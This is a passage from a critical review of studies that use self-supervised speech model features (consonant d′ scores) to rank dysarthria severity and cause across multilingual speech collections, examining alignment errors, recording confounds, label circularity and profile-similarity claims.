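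| COPAS (Dutch, mixed) | 218 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.95 |
| SAP (English, mixed) | 188 | −0.40 | no controls | −0.63 |

In MDSC, the correlation is close to its limit and much stronger than separating patients from controls would produce, so d′ must also order the patients by severity. SAP has no controls, so its correlation of −0.40 also reflects an ordering among patients. Average nasality d′ in SAP was 1.99 for mild, 1.38 for moderate and 0.83 for severe dysarthria, although only five speakers were severe. In the other four collections, the correlations could reflect an imperfect ordering of patients or just the gap between patients and controls. Calculating the correlations for patients alone would distinguish between these explanations.

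The comparison leaves out PC-GITA, a Spanish collection of 100 speakers spanning all four grades. PC-GITA seems to fit the overall pattern poorly, since removing it from the pooled data strengthened the nasality correlation from −0.55 to −0.66.

According to *CANDOR*, 106 of the speakers in COPAS do not have dysarthria. They include people who have a cleft palate, have impaired hearing or have had their larynx removed. These 106 speakers make up about a fifth of the patients in the first study. A cleft palate can lower nasality d′ as dysarthria does, but the cause is the shape of the mouth, not muscle control. The COPAS result therefore concerns unclear speech in general.

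### Six models and 3,374 speakers

The same group's larger study covers 25 collections and 12 languages and compares six models: the BASE and LARGE versions of HuBERT, the BASE versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and two multilingual models. The average of the five consonant scores correlated negatively with severity in every model (−0.50 to −0.56). The models also ranked the speakers similarly, with pairwise correlations from 0.78 to 0.97.

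This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to HuBERT. It is much weaker evidence against problems with the recordings or the phone boundaries, because all six models used the same ones. If the aligner misplaced a patient's phones, every model would give that patient a lower score.

For comparison, the group measured a speech recogniser's confidence on each frame. This simpler score correlated only weakly with severity (−0.13) and barely differed between healthy and mildly affected speakers. Running the same pipeline on MFCCs would be a closer comparison because it would show how much the neural model contributes. A simpler method would also be easier to check, even though a clinician may not care whether HuBERT learned nasality or it was already present in the sound.

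The average consonant score also differed by cause of dysarthria. People with Parkinson's disease scored about one standard deviation below healthy speakers, while people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke scored 1.5 to 1.8 below. The researchers think this is because Parkinson's disease makes movements smaller and slower but largely preserves their targets, whereas the other three conditions make articulation imprecise.

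Milder cases in the Parkinson's group could produce the same difference, so the researchers compared only speakers graded moderate. The profiles still differed. In Parkinson's disease, nasality and voicing were better preserved than manner, while in cerebral palsy all the consonant contrasts declined. But the grades come from different scales, so "moderate" may not mean the same severity in both groups. Almost all the speakers with Down syndrome or stroke also come from SAP, so it is hard to separate the effects of those conditions from the effects of how SAP was collected.

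### Equal numbers of tokens

Severely affected speakers often produce less speech, and a longer recording tended to go with a higher d′ even among healthy speakers. Muller and colleagues therefore asked whether the number of tokens explained the link with severity. Adjusting for it statistically changed the nasality correlation only from −0.547 to −0.548. They also recomputed the correlations with exactly 30 tokens per set from each speaker:

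| Feature | All tokens | 30 tokens per set |
|---|---|---|
| Nasality | −0.547 | −0.689 |
| Stridency | −0.486 | −0.595 |
| Manner | −0.474 | −0.521 |
| Sonorance | −0.529 | −0.536 |
| Voicing | −0.527 | −0.492 |

The paper reports that all five correlations became stronger, but the one for voicing became weaker. The two columns also cover different sets of speakers, because only 734 speakers had enough tokens for the second test. The nasality correlation strengthened from −0.547 to −0.689, but this may be because the second test left out speakers with short recordings, so the second value isn't simply a more accurate version of the first.

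The larger study has a better test of whether token counts explain the link between consonant d′ and severity. The researchers rescored 467 speakers, who all had at least 200 tokens per set, using fewer and fewer tokens. The correlation was −0.73 with 200 tokens and −0.75 with 20. When they instead included everyone with enough tokens for each test, it was −0.73 with 200 tokens but only −0.59 with 20, because the lower requirement let in nearly 400 more speakers. The correlation therefore depends much more on which speakers are included than on how many tokens each supplies, and token counts don't explain the link with severity.

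This doesn't show that short recordings work well in practice. The correlation was only −0.14 in the quarter of speakers with the fewest phones (27 to 127 each), compared with −0.71 in the quarter with the most. A short recording may repeat the same few words, while twenty tokens drawn at random from a long recording cover many. The speakers with short recordings also come from particular collections, which may differ in other ways.

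### When the aligner fails

A forced aligner locates the sounds of a transcript in a recording, and it is less accurate when the speaker pronounces them unclearly. *Robust Estimation of Hypernasality in Dysarthria with Acoustic Model Likelihood Features* (2019) compared automatic boundaries with hand-placed ones. The aligner worked well except for the speakers with the most severe hypernasality (too much air through the nose). For those speakers, alignment errors probably mainly determined the automatic score, and even a person could not have placed the boundaries precisely.

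Alignment errors can make an automatic score look better. *Consonant-Vowel Transition Models Based on Deep Learning for Objective Evaluation of Articulation* (2022) scored patients' articulation from the transitions between consonants and vowels, first with automatic boundaries and then with hand-corrected ones. The scores correlated more strongly with the ratings when the boundaries were automatic, probably because alignment errors increase with severity and so add information about severity to the score.

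If a speaker's true nasality d′ is 4.2 but the aligner misplaces a fifth of the nasals and a fifth of the stops, the measured d′ falls to 2.6, assuming the vectors for the misplaced tokens scatter around the midpoint between the two sets. The aligner would have to misplace about three in five phones to lower d′ to 1.1, the score of the speaker with severe dysarthria in TORGO. Alignment errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between those two speakers, but they could easily make a mild impairment look like a moderate one.

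Muller and colleagues used the number of aligned phones per sentence as a measure of alignment quality. Adjusting for it changed the severity correlations by no more than 3.8%. Removing the 10% of speakers with the fewest phones per sentence strengthened the correlations. Removing phones shorter than 30 milliseconds, about 9% of the total, changed the nasality correlation from −0.507 to −0.520.

The checks would detect an aligner that skips phones or squeezes them into very short intervals. They would mostly miss one that finds all the phones but puts them in the wrong places, because a sentence with 30 phones in its transcript can still yield 30 phones when half the boundaries are wrong. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that alignment explains only a small part of the relation. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that hand-marked boundaries would be a better control. Marking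 them for a few dozen speakers at each grade would be enough to see whether the drop in d′ remains.

Another option is to avoid forced alignment. Yeo, Liss and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition and Language-Specific Phonemic Contrast*, run a recogniser that can output phones from any language, match its output to the phonemes of the speaker's language and compare the result with the expected sequence. Their method needs no time boundaries in advance. The recogniser can also make mistakes, but if a speaker scores badly both with and without forced alignment, misplaced boundaries are less likely to be the cause.

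### Healthy speakers from other collections

Removing LibriSpeech weakened the pooled nasality correlation from −0.55 to −0.37, more than removing any other collection did. LibriSpeech supplied 150 healthy audiobook readers, many with very high scores. Muller and colleagues explain that these readers anchor the healthy end of the scale. That is true, but their high scores partly reflect the recordings rather than their speech.

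Healthy LibriSpeech readers had an average nasality d′ of 4.57, and SAP speakers with mild dysarthria averaged 1.99. But the healthy controls in UA-Speech averaged only 1.91 when every speaker supplied the same number of tokens. Pooling the data therefore treats much of the difference between audiobooks and clinical recordings as a difference in severity. Leaving SAP out of the larger study similarly weakens its overall correlation from −0.54 to −0.41.

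Controls from the same collection are safer, but they don't guarantee equal recording conditions. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, found that patients and controls in those two collections were recorded under different conditions. Most of the classifiers they tested could tell patients from controls as well from the non-speech segments as from the speech, and some did considerably better from the non-speech segments. A d′ score is less vulnerable to such differences than these classifiers are, because a constant hum shifts nasals and stops alike and cancels out. But noise that hides the burst of a stop or the murmur of a nasal would still lower the scores of whichever group had the noisier recordings.

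Healthy speakers have an advantage when they are scored on directions computed from their own speech. This could strengthen any correlation that includes controls, but it can't create an ordering among patients. For the patients in SAP, the correlations with severity differed by at most 0.009 whether Muller and colleagues computed the directions from LibriSpeech, from the controls in TORGO and UA-Speech, or from all of them together.

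### Where the severity grades come from

A correlation between d′ and severity would be circular if the severity grades came from d′. The first study avoids this problem because it used clinicians' ratings, listeners' judgements and intelligibility tests. The larger study might not, because it includes two collections, the Mandarin CDSD and the Italian IPVS, whose severity labels *CANDOR* describes as a model's output.

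The CDSD labels come from the d′ method. In *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) combined the nine d′ scores with two other measures to grade 1,181 speakers, 44 of them from CDSD. They needed the grades to train a separate severity classifier.

Few model-based grades can have affected the larger study's main correlation. Of its roughly 1,900 speakers, nearly 1,200 are healthy and 524 are patients from the first study whose grades came from other sources, so at most about 200 could have model-based grades. When the group repeated the analysis with only the 705 speakers who had a clinical assessment, the correlation was −0.452. The average consonant d′ fell from 2.75 for controls to 2.08, 1.75 and 1.15 for speakers with mild, moderate and severe dysarthria. The clinical-only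 result is safer to rely on, provided that none of its grades came from a model.

Clinical grades also differ in what they measure. *CANDOR* counts five kinds of clinical scale in the 15 collections that have severity labels. Some measure how many words a listener understands, patients rate themselves on one, and the scale in Neurovoz rates voice quality. No one has validated a way to convert one scale into another. A weak correlation between d′ and the Neurovoz scale may therefore mean that they measure different problems, rather than that d′ measures articulation poorly.

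### Speakers with voice disorders

If d′ measures articulation, it should stay normal in people whose only problem is their voice. The larger study tested this on 53 speakers from a German collection of voice disorders. These disorders affect the vocal folds but not the tongue, lips or velum. The speakers' scores were in the normal range and did not correlate significantly with severity.

The normal scores are useful evidence that a hoarse voice alone doesn't make d′ drop sharply. The lack of a significant correlation adds little evidence, because a test with 53 speakers would miss a true correlation of −0.3 about four times in ten. *CANDOR* also lists this collection as including dysarthric speakers, so the sample may not be limited to voice disorders.

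A stricter control would use speakers with normal articulation whose recordings are as noisy, or as hard to align, as those of patients. Researchers could create this control from existing recordings of healthy speakers by adding noise or by shifting the phone boundaries by amounts typical of severe dysarthria. If d′ then fell to a patient's level, the low score would not be specific to articulation.

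### Do profiles keep their shape across languages?

The larger study's most ambitious claim is that each cause of dysarthria has a profile whose shape stays the same across languages. For each cause and language, the group averaged each of the five consonant scores to form a profile, then compared each cause's profiles across languages by cosine similarity. The mean cosine was 0.987 for cerebral palsy in four languages, 0.979 for ALS in four and 0.973 for Parkinson's disease in six. If each cause had its own shape in every language, clinicians could recognise it in a language for which nobody had collected impaired speech.

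But profiles of positive scores easily have high cosines, as the Mandarin averages for nasality, stridency and sonorance show:

| Mandarin speakers | Nasality | Stridency | Sonorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5.64 | 3.63 | 3.99 |
| Severe dysarthria | 1.48 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Share that remains | 26% | 20% | 25% |

The severe profile has lost about three quarters of every contrast, yet its cosine with the healthy profile is

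$$\frac{5.64\cdot1.48+3.63\cdot0.71+3.99\cdot0.98}{7.80\cdot1.91}=0.99.$$

The healthy Spanish averages for the same features are 2.84, 3.09 and 2.00, and their cosine with the healthy Mandarin profile is 0.97. By this measure, healthy Mandarin speakers resemble Mandarin speakers with severe dysarthria more than they resemble healthy Spanish speakers. A cosine above 0.95 therefore can't show that two groups have the same disease, or even that both are ill.

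The group's own permutation test supports the same conclusion. They shuffled the causes of dysarthria among the speakers of each language, so that a "Parkinson's" group contained people with various conditions, and recomputed the cosines. The mean cosine was 0.979 for the real Parkinson's groups and 0.982 for the shuffled ones. The p-value was 0.84, meaning that about 84% of shuffles gave profiles at least as similar as the real ones.

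They conclude that the result shows stable profile shapes but not independence from language, and attribute the high cosines to similar profiles among people with the same condition. Even this narrower reading seems to claim too much. If sharing a condition made profiles more alike, mixing conditions should have lowered the cosine, but it did not. The simplest explanation is that most speakers have roughly the same profile shape, whatever their condition. The cosine of 0.99 between the healthy and severe Mandarin profiles also fits this explanation.

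A better test would divide each score by the healthy average for the same language and task, as in the last row of the table, and then subtract each profile's own average. The remaining pattern would show which contrasts have declined more than the others. If the pattern for Parkinson's disease in Spanish resembled the one for Parkinson's disease in Slovak more than the one for cerebral palsy in either language, that would be evidence for a pattern specific to the disease.

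The same caution applies to the grades that Muller and colleagues derived from d′. They report a cosine above 0.95 between the average profiles of speakers with d′-based grades and those with clinical grades. They take this as a sign of close agreement, but almost any two groups of speakers would produce a cosine that high.

### Ranking speakers

The evidence supports using d′ to rank groups of speakers by severity within a single collection, where everyone performs the same task under the same conditions. MDSC is the best example. In SAP, d′ still partly orders patients with mixed causes by severity, but with a correlation of −0.40, many pairs of patients will be in the wrong order.

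Assigning a grade to a patient from a new collection is much harder. Muller and colleagues compared their d′-based grades with independent clinical ones for 415 people from Czech, German and Spanish collections of Parkinson's speech. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's κ that gives partial credit for near misses, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. κ was 0.02 for Czech, 0.04 for German and 0.18 for Spanish, so the grades don't transfer. The ranking of patients could still be useful, because a shifted cut-off can greatly lower κ even if the order is right. Muller and colleagues describe the grades as a training signal, not a clinical estimate.

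For cerebral palsy, adding 188 speakers with d′-based grades to the training data raised a classifier's F1 score from 0.786 to 0.829. But each model was trained only once and tested on its own held-out set, so part of the gain may come from differences in the training runs or the test speakers.

Screening has similar limits. In the first study, a stridency d′ below 1.43 identified severe dysarthria with 85% sensitivity and 82% specificity. Because only 58 of the 867 speakers had severe dysarthria, the cut-off would flag about 49 of them and 146 other speakers. Three in four flagged speakers would therefore not have severe dysarthria, though many would have a milder form. Muller and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same speakers, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

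Following one patient over time avoids many of these problems, since the person can use the same microphone and read the same text at every visit. In a pilot with French speakers, one person with ALS had a voicing d′ of 2.50 at the moderate stage and 2.14 at the severe stage. But if each recording had 100 voiced and 100 voiceless consonants, two recordings of an unchanged voice would typically differ by about 0.26 because they contain different tokens. This patient's drop of 0.36 is only 1.4 times as large. Recording patients repeatedly on nearby days would show how much their scores vary when the disease hasn't changed.

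### Diagnosing the cause

The results are poor for diagnosis. The larger study had six groups, one of healthy speakers and one for each of five conditions, and assigned each speaker to the group with the nearest average consonant profile. The test speakers came from collections that were not used to compute those averages. Accuracy was 40.3%, but healthy speakers made up about two fifths of the sample, so answering "healthy" every time would have done about as well. The macro F1 score, which gives each group equal weight, was 22.6%. The classifier almost never identified Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome or stroke correctly, with F1 scores below 3% for each.

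The group states that the profiles describe populations and can't diagnose individuals. The averages for Parkinson's disease and the three more severe conditions lie 0.84 standard deviations apart, but two equally large groups separated by that much would still overlap enough that the best cut-off between them would misclassify about a third of the people.

HuBERT's activations may contain more information about the cause of a speaker's dysarthria than the d′ scores keep. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged HuBERT LARGE's activations over each utterance in SAP and trained a linear classifier to identify five causes. The classifier reached 82.5% accuracy on new speakers, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.95. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 35 of the 51 test speakers had Parkinson's disease, and a classifier using Whisper's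 activations reached 74% accuracy with an area of only 0.55.

An average over a whole utterance also contains information about the speaker's voice and age. People with Parkinson's disease tend to be older than people with Down syndrome, so a classifier could separate them partly by how old they sound. SAP doesn't release individual ages, so Zhong and colleagues could not check this. Participants also reported the causes of their dysarthria themselves, and all the speakers come from one collection. The d′ classifier was tested on collections it had not seen, which is harder, so the two results don't show how much information d′ discards. Training both classifiers on SAP and testing them on another collection would measure that loss.

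No independent group seems to have replicated the severity results since April 2026. Overlapping teams produced the larger study, the severity classifier and *CANDOR*, which share many of the same recordings. The code is public, so anyone with access to patient recordings could attempt a replication fairly easily. The most useful replication would record new patients and controls with the same microphone and reading text, check the phone boundaries by hand, and have therapists grade the speech without seeing the scores.
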